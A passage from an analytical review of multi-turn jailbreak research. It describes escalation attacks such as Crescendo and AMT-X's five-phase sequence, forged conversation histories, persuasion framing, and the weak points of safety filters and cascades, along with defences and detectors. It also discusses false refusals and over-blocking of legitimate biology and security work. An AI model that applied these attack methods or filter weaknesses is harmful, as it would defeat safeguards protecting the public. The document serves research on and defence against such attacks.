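Cisco also publishes a leaderboard that gives equal weight to single-prompt and multi-turn resistance, as Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain. By that formula, GPT-5.4's results in the May study would give it a score of about 86%, in the top band ("excellent"), even though almost a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. A buyer whose product is used for long conversations should look at the multi-turn figure separately.

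Open-weight models showed a similar spread in an earlier Cisco study. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* gives multi-turn success rates for eight such models, from 25.9% on a small Google model to 92.8% on Mistral Large-2. According to Cisco, these rates were two to ten times as high as those for single prompts.

In July 2026, Cisco's researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversations around the models' restrictions. Constantin (2026) relayed the result from the *Wall Street Journal* in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The result shows that escalation could still work on leading chatbots in one of the areas that developers guard most closely, but not that it usually works. The headline's 88% success rate probably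 does not describe these three chatbots, because it matches the highest figure in the May study, which belongs to Grok 4.1 Fast.

### AMT-X and the effect of a stricter judge

AMT-X, which Shen and colleagues built at the Singapore company AIFT, replaces Crescendo's improvisation with a fixed sequence of five phases. The attacker model first learns what the target can do and then provokes a refusal. Next, it points out that the refusal seems inconsistent with the target's stated abilities, presents the request as part of a legitimate task, and asks for the complete answer. In each phase, it chooses from a library of 31 techniques based on how firmly the target is refusing and how much it has already revealed.

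Shen and colleagues tried one request from each of seven categories on six models, for a total of 42 attacks. Each attack could last up to 15 turns, and they ran the whole set three times. An answer met their lenient standard if it was complete, contained real values, or gave specific steps that someone could follow. It had to do all three to meet the strict standard. A reply that listed the sauce's real ingredients but no quantities or method might meet only the lenient standard.

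| Run | Lenient ASR | Strict ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 66.7% |
| B | 97.6% | 69.0% |
| C | 97.6% | 78.6% |

In run A, a third of the apparent successes did not meet the strict standard. The same conversations could therefore be reported as a success rate of 100% or two-thirds, depending on the standard used. The strict rate also varied by 12 percentage points, or five attacks out of 42, between runs with identical settings.

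Even the strict rate depends on an unreliable judge, a panel of three small models that debate each reply and vote on it. In a pilot with 34 replies labelled by people, the panel missed one of the 20 harmful replies but wrongly flagged five of the 14 harmless ones, or 36%. An attack can draw up to three final answers from the target, and each gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless reply. Plain refusals are probably easier to judge than the replies in the pilot, so wrong flags may be less common in the attacks themselves. Shen and colleagues call the pilot a sanity check, not proof that the judge is accurate.

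The attacker model also receives the judge's scores during the conversation, so it can learn what scores well with this particular judge, whether or not the answer would be useful to a real attacker. Crescendomation has the same weakness. A separate judge whose scores the attacker model never sees would give a fairer final score.

To find out which phases mattered, Shen and colleagues stopped the attack early. By the lenient standard, 12 of the 42 attacks succeeded when stopped after the provoked refusal, and 15 when stopped after the alleged inconsistency. Including the legitimate-task phase raised the number to 41, the same as in the full attack. This jump is limited evidence for gradual persuasion because the shortened attacks also left out the messages most likely to draw out a full answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether those messages would have worked without the earlier ones.

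In run C, attacks on Mistral's model met the strict standard on all seven requests and lasted an average of 1.3 turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed on all seven, after an average of 3.1 turns. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 did best, each failing on four requests by the strict standard. By the lenient standard, GPT-5.2 was the only model to resist any request, and it resisted only the one about biological weapons. With only seven requests per model, these differences are suggestive at most.

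### Which models resist

Cisco's study and the AMT-X study both tested GPT-5.2. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 23.5% of the time, while AMT-X succeeded on six of the seven requests in run C by the lenient standard and on four by the strict one. The two studies used different requests, attacks and judges. Shen and colleagues did not run Crescendo under their own judge, and they don't claim that AMT-X is stronger.

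Of the models Cisco tested, the five Claude models, the two small GPT-5.4 models and Nova 2 Lite resisted best, with multi-turn attack success rates of 8% to 16%. AMT-X was not tried on any of them. The July demonstration shows that a chatbot with a low average success rate for attacks can still be jailbroken in some conversations.

Neither study covers the newest models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which held up against the static attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Cisco's results give good reason to test how these two models handle multi-turn conversations. Gray Swan's averages for GPT-6.2 Astra don't show its resistance to escalation separately.

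## Controlled experiments on why escalation works

An escalating conversation could succeed for two reasons. The earlier exchanges may make the target model less likely to refuse, so that it answers a request it would reject if asked alone. Or the conversation may give the attacker more tries, since every turn is another chance and software such as Crescendomation deletes failed attempts. Operators can limit the number of tries, but a limit does little against a lead-up that works the first time.

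The success rate of a complete attack reflects both the context and the number of tries. To separate these effects, researchers have to change the context while holding the number of tries fixed, or compare different attacks that are allowed the same number of tries.

### Removing turns from a conversation

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* breaks a short, successful Crescendo conversation into its three requests. The target was Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, and the harmless task was to write a paragraph containing a certain swear word. Request A asks for a short history of English swearing, B for a short history of the word, and C for a paragraph using "it".

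Llama 2 usually began refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant answers with "Sure", so the researchers measured success by the probability that the first word would be "Sure".

| Requests sent | Probability that the last one succeeds |
|---|---|
| B alone | 36.2% |
| A, then B | 99.99% |
| B, then C | 17.3% |
| A, B, then C | 99.9% |
| A, B, then C reworded to name the word | Under 1% |

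Each figure is the probability of success on a single try, so retries can't explain the differences. Request A contains nothing forbidden, but leaving it out cut the chance of success on C from near certainty to about one in six.

The early turns, A and B, seem more likely to work by supplying the subject, which leaves nothing in the final message to trigger a refusal, than by weakening the model's safeguards in general. The last row has the same history as the row above, but the model almost always refused once the final request named the word, even by its usual euphemism. If the safeguards had been weakened in general, this rewording should have mattered much less.

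The researchers also cut the model's reply to B down to its first sentence and restored the rest one sentence at a time before sending C. The probability of "Sure" rose as the text grew, except where a sentence noted that the word was controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the probability still climbed to 100% without it, so the build-up of related text mattered more than any one phrase.

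The experiment is well controlled, but it covers only one conversation, one task and one old model. The first word is also only a rough indicator of the full answer, since a reply that opens with "Sure" can still be mild. Developers probably put more effort into refusals about weapons than into refusals about swearing, so the percentages may not apply to dangerous requests.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, ran a similar test on many conversations, using an attacker model they had trained for the purpose. They removed one earlier exchange at a time, kept the attacker's final message, and had the target answer it again. In successful attacks, 47.1% of the removals made the attack fail. In failed attacks, 5.9% of the removals produced a success, so a few turns had been hurting the attacker.

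The 47.1% figure is probably too high. Models answer somewhat randomly, so some of the new replies would have been refusals even with the full history. Rerunning the models with the full history would show how many. Another error lowers the figure, because if two turns have the same effect, removing either one leaves the other in place and both look redundant.

Successful conversations also tended to start with harmless messages and become more harmful later. Failed ones often became harmful too early or stayed harmless to the end. Against Qwen2.5-7B the attacker could recover from an early refusal, but against GPT-OSS-20B it rarely did.

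### What changes inside the model

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines how context affects a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. It compares the small model Llama-3-8B with a version that has "circuit breakers", a defence that interrupts harmful answers while the model is writing them.

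To add circuit breakers, developers fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of harmful and ordinary text. On the harmful examples, training minimises

max(0, cos(r, r′)),

where r is the original model's representation of the text, r′ is the copy's, and cos is their cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the copy's representations of harmful text away from the ones the original would use to continue it. A second term keeps the representations of ordinary text as they were. When the copy starts on a harmful answer, it may break off into nonsense.

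In their developers' tests, the defence known as circuit breakers limited single-prompt attacks that were not in the training data to an average success rate of 3.8%. It was much less effective against Crescendo. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated version of Crescendo 20 times on each of ten forbidden tasks, and the judge model scored 54.2% of the attacks as successful with circuit breakers and 64.2% without them.

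The 3.8% and 54.2% figures come from different requests and different judges, and each Crescendo run allowed up to ten turns and ten deleted refusals, so the gap between them doesn't measure what context adds. Because the judge model's verdicts didn't always match their definition of success, the researchers carried out five attacks by hand for their detailed analysis and checked the results themselves.

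The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish harmful text from ordinary text by its representations, using 2,400 single-prompt exchanges of each kind. It correctly classified more than 99% of exchanges it had not seen. They then applied it to the final, forbidden answer from each Crescendo conversation, keeping the answer's wording the same and changing only what came before it.

The classifier labelled far more of the answer's tokens harmful when the answer followed a blunt request than when it followed the Crescendo conversation. The share generally fell as the researchers included more of the earlier turns, and in most cases the sharpest drop came with the first added turn. The researchers suggest that because no single message is plainly harmful, the model's representations stay in the region typical of ordinary text, so they trigger neither refusals nor circuit breakers.

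Two variations help show which part of the conversation matters. When the researchers pasted the whole conversation into one user message, the classifier's results were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. When they hid the model's earlier replies, the harmful share rose in some conversations but hardly changed in others. Crescendo's inventors emphasise the model's replies, but the attacker's own innocuous wording may therefore matter as much.

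Five successful conversations with one small model are weak evidence. The classifier also learned only from single-prompt exchanges, so it may be responding to some other difference between long and short conversations, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Placing the same forbidden answers after long conversations about unrelated topics would test this. If the share classified as harmful fell just as far, length alone would explain the result.

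### Fabricated histories

If escalation works because of the text in the conversation history, an attacker should be able to write that text instead of eliciting it from the model. Arif, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 21 open-weight models in *One Word at a Time*. They built up a series of very short replies related to a forbidden request. In one version the model produced the replies, and in another the researchers forged them.

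The forged replies had a higher success rate on 20 of the 21 models, but the comparison favored them. Arif and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of three forged histories worked, and those histories were longer than the real ones. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with four replies in each history, the rates were almost identical, at 71.7% for real replies and 71.5% for forged ones.

A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the conversation history. Arif and colleagues prefilled the model's answer with and without a forged history before it. On the same 520 AdvBench requests, adding the history raised the success rate for 16 of the 21 models, by up to 44.6 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant for 14 of them. The attacker had only one attempt in both versions. However, the final request was worded differently in each, so the history may not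 explain the whole gain.

They also measured a refusal signal inside Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the model's average representation when complying from its average when refusing, then calculated how far other representations point in the resulting direction. Plain forbidden requests gave a strong signal. When a history preceded the request, the signal fell sharply, even below zero, and it shifted progressively as the history grew. This is more direct evidence of weakened refusal than the classifier results, but it also comes from one small model.

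Commercial models can be vulnerable to fabricated conversation histories too. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to write whole dialogues that ended in a forbidden request. They developed these against GPT-OSS-120B and sent the 40 most harmful, unchanged, to five closed models. The dialogues succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

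Each dialogue was sent to the target in a single query, so it could not lead the target step by step. But the attacker had already made many attempts on the open model, and the 40 dialogues were the best of that search. The test therefore shows that an attacker can search for attacks on one model and use them on another. It does not show that a conversational format beats a single prompt found through an equally thorough search. The attacks with low success rates on Claude were developed against another company's model, and a search aimed at Claude might do better.

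### Persuasion and prior commitment

Crescendo's inventors compare their attack to the foot-in-the-door technique, which relies on what psychologists call commitment. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have tested commitment and other principles of persuasion, such as authority and unity, on chatbots.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. According to GeekWire, the researchers held 28,000 conversations in which they asked the chatbot either to call the user a jerk or to give instructions for a chemical synthesis. The 72.0% figure therefore combines compliance with a harmless request and a more serious one. Meincke and colleagues now describe the study as preliminary.

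Their larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), covers 126,000 conversations with three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Persuasion raised compliance with requests about making regulated drugs from 35.3% to 51.3%. These rates are per conversation, so an attacker who retried after a refusal would presumably succeed more often.

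The study is large enough to be good evidence that framing changes what models agree to, even when they reason first. It is weaker evidence about escalation because its averages combine commitment with principles that need no earlier exchange, such as an appeal to authority. The models also complied with more than a third of the requests without any persuasion, so their safeguards were not strong to begin with.

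If a model is more likely to comply after agreeing to an earlier request, it may only be continuing the pattern of compliance in its context. The effect doesn't establish a desire to be consistent, as a person might have. To separate these explanations, researchers could forge the earlier agreement or have the model first agree to something small but unrelated.

### Comparisons between complete attacks

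These experiments show that context can matter when the number of tries is fixed. They don't show how much context contributes to a complete attack, which also includes retries, and neither do most published comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) report in *AutoAdv* that their attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% of the time in up to five. They attribute the gain to gradual steering and to defences that erode over a long exchange. But the attacker model takes another turn only after a failure, so the five-turn version gets up to five tries. Five independent tries at 35% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real tries are not independent, so rewriting the prompt after each refusal may well have helped, but the experiment provides no evidence that the accumulated conversation did.

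*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) applies the same objection to multi-turn attacks in general, arguing that they are roughly as effective as resampling a single-turn attack several times.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of retries. Its multi-turn attacks are fixed scripts of two to six messages, and each was run once for this comparison. The scripts succeeded more often than single prompts for the same forbidden goals, and the gap grew with the number of turns. But the comparison is unfair in other ways. A different model wrote the single prompts, and the scripts were selected because they had already worked on several test models. A six-message script also gets six replies from the target, while a single prompt gets one.

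Song and colleagues also report gains of up to 44.8% for six-turn scripts in the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst. Choosing the worst categories exaggerates the gain, since some will have scored low by chance. The choice of judge matters even more. On one small DeepSeek model, the scripts' success rate was 83.3% with one judge model and 26.6% with another.

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, controlled the content much more tightly. They disguised forbidden requests with a word-substitution code, then sent the same text either as one message or in pieces over several turns. Each version asked for the forbidden answer once, and people labelled the replies. The single-turn version succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn version 24.1%, so splitting the text made little difference on average.

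The averages combine models that behaved differently. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single message. With GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none only over several turns. But Gibbs and colleagues ran each version once, and percentages like those for Claude could come from as few as 12 successful attacks. Sending the same version twice would also sometimes give different results, and without knowing how often, it is hard to tell how many of the differences between the single-message and multi-turn versions are due to the format.

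This study is the fairest comparison of formats, but it hardly tests escalation. The early messages contain pieces of a code rather than harmless questions about the subject, and the attacker never responds to what the model writes. The study shows that spreading a request over several messages doesn't by itself make it much more effective. Crescendo could still work because of what its messages contain.

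### Equal budgets for multi-turn attacks

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. Each attack ran with its original settings, capped at 50 messages, and with a shared budget of at most ten messages to the target, three retries per turn and no restarts. Each attack's own judge first decided whether it had succeeded. For the last column of the table, a success also had to satisfy all three judges in the study. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded on GPT-5.

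| Attack | Original settings | Limited budget | Limited budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 18.3 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 25.2 |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker (a later version of ActorAttack) | 35.2 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 7.6 |

Crescendo came last and Chain of Attack first with the original settings. With the limited budget and stricter scoring, Crescendo came second, and first on the other three models tested. Much of the apparent progress on this benchmark since Crescendo came from extra tries and lenient scoring.

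Crescendo performed almost as well with the smaller budget. This favours context as the explanation, since an attack that depended mainly on retries should have done worse when the researchers removed most of them. However, Crescendo still had up to ten messages, and Zhang and colleagues compared it only with other multi-turn attacks, so ten well-written single prompts might have done as well.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks. Replacing the component that writes Crescendo's messages substantially reduced the attack's success rate, while changing how Crescendo rewrote refused messages or decided when to restart had less effect. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after receiving the target's last reply, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance. This suggests that adapting to the conversation helps, although the message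 writers also differ in other ways.

He et al. compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks using the same judge throughout. Averaged over three models and three sets of requests, the single-turn attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 40.9% of the time, ahead of the multi-turn attacks ActorAttack (36.6%) and Crescendo (28.7%). But on GPT-OSS-20B, the newest of the three models, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on only 3.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 10.7% for Crescendo and 40.9% for ActorAttack. This may be because developers have trained newer models harder against single prompts than against conversations. The rates count one run of each attack per request, but a run can involve many queries, so the attacks may not have had the same number of tries.

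### A test that would decide

The strongest evidence that context helps escalation work comes from experiments that rule out retries. On Llama 2, one harmless opening question changed a probable refusal into near-certain compliance. Forged conversation histories raised success rates on most of the open models that Arif and colleagues tested, and weakened the refusal signal in the one model they examined for it. Repetition alone would not explain why the same final message fails when an earlier exchange is missing.

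The best argument that extra tries explain escalation's success is that nobody has shown a large advantage for escalation over single prompts when both get the same number of tries. The gap was three percentage points in the comparison that matched content most closely, and the 51-point gap in *AutoAdv* is about what repetition would produce. The success of Best-of-N also shows that repeated tries can be very effective without any conversation.

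Both effects are probably real, and both sides can be right about different attacks. Context can clearly make a model more willing to answer, but there is much less evidence that this explains most of the success of complete attacks on current models.

A decisive experiment would give several attackers the same requests, the same current target models and the same number of messages, counting any that the attacker later deletes. One attacker would hold an escalating conversation. Another would rewrite a single prompt after every refusal and send it in a new conversation, so it could learn from failures without building up a history. A third would resend the plain request. To check whether any long history would work as well, the testers would also send the final message of each successful escalation after an unrelated conversation of the same length. A judge that none of the attackers had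 used for feedback would score the replies.

The testers would need to count both messages and forbidden requests, because an escalating attacker may ask for the forbidden answer only once in five messages, while an attacker using single prompts asks five times. Counting messages therefore favours single prompts, and counting forbidden requests favours escalation. If escalation still came out ahead when counted by messages, extra tries could not explain its success. If it came out ahead only when counted by forbidden requests, the lead-up would make each request more likely to succeed but would use as many messages as it saved.

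## Tests of safety filters and other defences

An operator can stop escalation without knowing why it works. A separate program that detects a forbidden answer, or a conversation heading towards one, can end the exchange even when the target model would comply. But such programs cost money to run and also interrupt harmless conversations.

### How filters work

Most safety filters are classifiers that score text by how likely it is to be harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

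Input and output filters can both work this way. Chatbots display their replies as they generate them, so an output classifier usually produces a new score after each token, and the system stops the reply once a score crosses the threshold. An exchange classifier scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

Other filters use the target model's internal representations, also called activations. The simplest is a linear probe:

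score = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The target model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no cost. Circuit breakers also work on internal representations, but they change the model itself.

To save money, an operator can arrange classifiers in a cascade, in which a cheap screen checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive classifier. The average cost per exchange is

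c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the screen, c₂ is the cost of the second classifier and e is the share of exchanges passed on. The screen can be oversensitive because a flag leads only to a second check. But an attack that gets past the screen never reaches the second classifier, so a cascade can't catch anything that the screen misses.

Each design has a characteristic weakness:

| Design | Attack that strains it | Reason |
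|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Encodings | The target model may decode text that the classifier cannot |
| Output classifier | Disguised replies | The reply may look harmless without the user's message |
| Any filter that scores one message at a time | Escalating conversations | No single message has to look harmful |
| Any single layer | Composites | One primitive can get past the filter while another gets past safety training |

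### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its own filters. To build them, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers use software to translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and a model to invent further attacks. They then fine-tune language models on all this material and ordinary harmless text. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new examples.

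The paper describes two systems. The first, a prototype that Anthropic offered to outside red-teamers in a bug bounty, would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. The second, an improved version, used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content, and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

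Many of the test attacks were composites. The researchers kept only attacks that drew harmful answers from a model without refusal training, so that broken prompts did not inflate the filters' results. They also held out 5,681 attempts that used primitives and disguises absent from the training data. The filters detected some of these new techniques, but the attacks were static and all aimed at the same ten questions about chemical weapons.

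The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was larger for chemistry questions. The false positive rate also depends on the subjects covered. It was about 1.74% on ordinary traffic when the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider constitution, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

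Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer of the prototype contributed, using a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. The attack success rate was 16% with no safeguards, 14% with safety training, 2% with an added input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate without safeguards was low because the red-teamers had often changed the meaning of the question to get past the filters. Safety training made little difference on these prompts, while the output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

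### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two kinds of attack that defeated the older design. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through a long harmless text and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in metaphors or substitute words. If the cooking assistant gave its recipe as a weather report, an output classifier that never received the user's message would probably miss it.

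These disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that weaken the model less.

An exchange classifier makes both attacks harder, but it used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. The researchers then built a cascade, in which a screen about a third the size of the second classifier checked all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. The cascade therefore used roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. Newer models and better engineering reduced compute further.

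Finally, they replaced the screen with a linear probe. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may open with the same sentence as a harmless one. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give that sentence a middling score. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

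On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging two ordinary classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best mix using the same exchanges they tested it on, which inflates the result a little. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

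The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then combines their scores. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
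|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and 3.5% as much as the older filters. If those filters still added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the new system would add less than 1%.

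The evidence that each design is more robust than the last is much weaker, because the counts are small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, red-teamers would find on average 1.75 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models, the questions and the rewards also changed between rounds.

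Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate, measured by running it silently on real traffic in December 2025, with the 0.38% from the earlier paper. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the change of design.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, and that a filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. Ten million conversations would include 100 attacks. The filter would flag 95 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about 1% of the flags would be real. In general, the share of flags that are real is

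d × r ÷ [d × r + f × (1 − r)],

where d is the detection rate, r is the share of conversations that are attacks and f is the false positive rate.

Catching every attack would raise the share of flags that are real attacks only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double it, to 1.9%. For half the flags to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 100,000.

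The harm from false flags depends on how the operator responds to a flag. If the operator only blocks the reply, an innocent user loses one answer, but an operator who banned every flagged account would ban roughly a hundred innocent people for each attacker.

Errors also add up over a conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 messages is

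1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%.

In practice, errors cluster among certain users. A toxicology student may trigger the filter every day while most users never do, so fewer conversations contain a false alarm than the formula predicts, but the same people are affected repeatedly. This also complicates account enforcement, because repeated flags are better evidence of an attack than a single flag but may also come from a professional who works on a sensitive subject.

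### Safeguards on Claude Fable models

When a request to Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 is flagged, Anthropic often sends it to a weaker model instead of refusing it, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Flagged requests about biology, chemistry or the development of frontier language models go to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from either model. API customers have to set up rerouting themselves.

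Rerouting a flagged request to a weaker model makes a false alarm less annoying, since the user still gets an answer. It also limits what an attacker can gain, because the weaker model has less knowledge that could be dangerous and has its own safeguards. The filters cover everything the model processes, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't type can trigger rerouting.

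Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. In cybersecurity, Anthropic aims to block malware development and professional penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems. The filters should allow debugging and routine security work, but the margin blocks some of that too.

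Fable 5's safeguards restricted biology most, blocking almost all questions on the subject when the model launched in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in August. Fable still reroutes questions on virology, toxicology and drug design, so Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional biology research.

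Anthropic's early figures, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, show no rerouting in more than 95% of Fable sessions. Rerouting therefore occurred in up to 5% of sessions, far above the 0.05% refusal rate for the filters on Sonnet 4.5. The figures aren't directly comparable because a session contains many requests, but the gap is consistent with Fable's filters blocking a much wider range of subjects. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, though still more than Opus 5.

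Rerouting also complicates testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Jailbreak testers face the same difficulty, and may count a reply from Opus as a failure of Fable's safeguards if they don't record which model answered.

### Reminders in the prompt

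Adding defensive text to the prompt takes far fewer resources. Crescendo's inventors tested two such defences, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, on GPT-4 in 2024. Both wrap each user message in a template with an instruction to remain ethical.

Both defences made Crescendo less successful on some of the harder tasks but had little effect on others. Self-Reminder does not limit retries, and when the researchers let the attacker delete up to 20 refused messages instead of 10, the attack succeeded on a task that Self-Reminder had blocked. The tests used GPT-4, which is long out of date, so the results show only how the defences performed at the time.

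### Detectors for whole conversations

To catch escalation, a detector can track risk from one turn to the next. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, do this without training a new classifier. They prompt a language model to score the latest message for risk from 1 to 5, to check the conversation for signs of escalation, and to judge whether the target's last reply could help an attacker. The combined score is

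F = R + [1 − (R − 1) ÷ 4] × H,

where R is the score of the latest message and H combines the warnings from the previous turn. History counts fully when the latest message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when the message is plainly dangerous (R = 5). The system also adds a penalty if the score keeps rising.

Suppose someone asks the cooking assistant to put its last answer into steps. The message looks mild, so R is 2, and without any warnings the assistant answers normally. If the earlier turns had been getting closer to the house sauce and H were 2.5 (an invented value), F would be 2 + 0.75 × 2.5 ≈ 3.9, which is above the refusal threshold of 3.5. After one refusal, the system refuses everything else in the conversation.

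Ma and colleagues tested the defence THRD on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The multi-turn attack X-Teaming succeeded 87% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0.2% to 4.0% with THRD. THRD also reduced the success rate of Tempest, an attack that explores several branches of a conversation at once, from between 73% and 90% to between 0.5% and 2.1%. Two defences designed for single prompts, PROACT and SAGE, blocked every attempt by AutoDAN, a single-prompt attack. When Ma and colleagues applied them turn by turn on Qwen, X-Teaming still succeeded 64% to 86% of the time.

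THRD caught only 18% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29% on Llama at the first message, but it caught most of the rest at the second. Without the check on the conversation's history, the attack success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 26%. In a separate test against Tempest, shuffling the earlier turns made little difference, which suggests that their content matters more than their order.

The extra checks took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card, too slow for most chatbots. The evidence on false alarms is also limited. THRD raised refusals by 2.8 percentage points on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. XSTest consists of single prompts, so it doesn't measure how often THRD would interrupt a long harmless conversation, which matters a great deal when one false alarm ends it.

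In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) show how misleading it can be to test a detector on an easy set of harmless conversations. They tested GradSafe, which adds the word "Sure" after a user's message as if the model had agreed. It then computes the gradient, which is how the model's weights would have to change to make that agreement more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores each message by how closely its gradient matches that direction. For conversations, the researchers scored groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score.

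The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. With groups of three messages, the AUC for 537 jailbreaks written by people was 0.98 against short, harmless chats generated by a model. It fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the generated chats flagged 91% of the real ones. Some of the WildChat conversations contain actual jailbreak prompts, so the true false positive rate is a little lower, but the detector would still be unusable at that threshold.

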